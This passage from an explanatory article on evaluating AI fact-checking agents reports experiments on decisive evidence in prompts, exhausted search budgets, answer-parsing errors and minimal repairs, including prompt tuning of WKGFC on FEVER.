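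| Decisive passage in the prompt | +57.1 (42.6 to 70.0) | +26.0 (10.0 to 42.0) |

With the page listed first, each agent saw it in every run but opened a decisive source in fewer than half of them, so better ranking alone would leave many of these errors in place. The decisive passage also beat a neutral one by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, so the gain from the passage did not come only from adding text to the prompt.

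Nemotron gained less partly because it often failed to finish. In 19 of 51 runs that began with the decisive passage in the prompt, it used all 20 search rounds and then returned no answer, even when asked for one. It answered correctly in only 21 of the 51 runs. Without a search tool, it was right in 93 of 104 attempts at the same questions with the same passages. This comparison approximates the experiment of forbidding further searches, although the passages were also in a different part of the prompt. The 19 unfinished runs had the evidence they needed before the first search, so their exhausted budgets don't show that the limit was too low.

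The results with search are less certain than those from the larger test without it. In the small experiment, Pagadala and colleagues ran each question once per condition, with the models' extended reasoning switched off, and language models, not people, reviewed the passages. In the larger test, "complete" evidence had to contain the answer but didn't have to prove every step towards it. The insistent user differed from the confident reply in speaker and wording, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The wrong answers also came from the models' memory, so an agent might respond differently to an error it made during a search.

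Errors in how a program reads answers can also make them look repaired or damaged when they weren't. In a side test with a small model, an earlier wrong answer seemed to reduce the number of correct replies from 154 out of 400 to none. Pagadala and colleagues found that every reply scored as wrong contained the right answer, followed by a source marker that the prompt had asked for. After they removed the markers, all 800 replies were scored as correct.

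### Choosing between repairs

A failure may have more than one repair. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026), which studies groups of cooperating agents, looks for every minimal repair, a set of changes that makes the run succeed when no smaller part of the set would. Suppose a fact-checker runs out of searches while it still treats the Veldra Town Hall's renovation year as its opening year. A better last query might find the right year. Another repair might combine a check that rejects the renovation year with a higher limit that lets the agent search again. Testing the higher limit alone would suggest that the budget didn't matter, even though raising it is part of a repair that works.

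A repair aimed at one class of errors can't correct more errors than the class contains, but a small class can still be the best place to start. Pavlíček and colleagues found only five self-contradictory verdicts, and one simple change to the program would have corrected them all. Missing web pages accompanied many more errors, but adding those pages would take more work, and the search might still miss them or the judge might misread them.

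Gong and colleagues have made one change that could be tested this way. Tuning WKGFC's prompts raised its balanced accuracy on FEVER by 2.8 points, or about 37 more correct verdicts overall. The tuning was meant to improve decisions about when to search and when to stop, but the paper does not report how many errors of each class it removed. The researchers could compare the trajectories for all 1,332 claims before and after tuning to count how many early errors the tuning corrected and how many correct early verdicts it made wrong.
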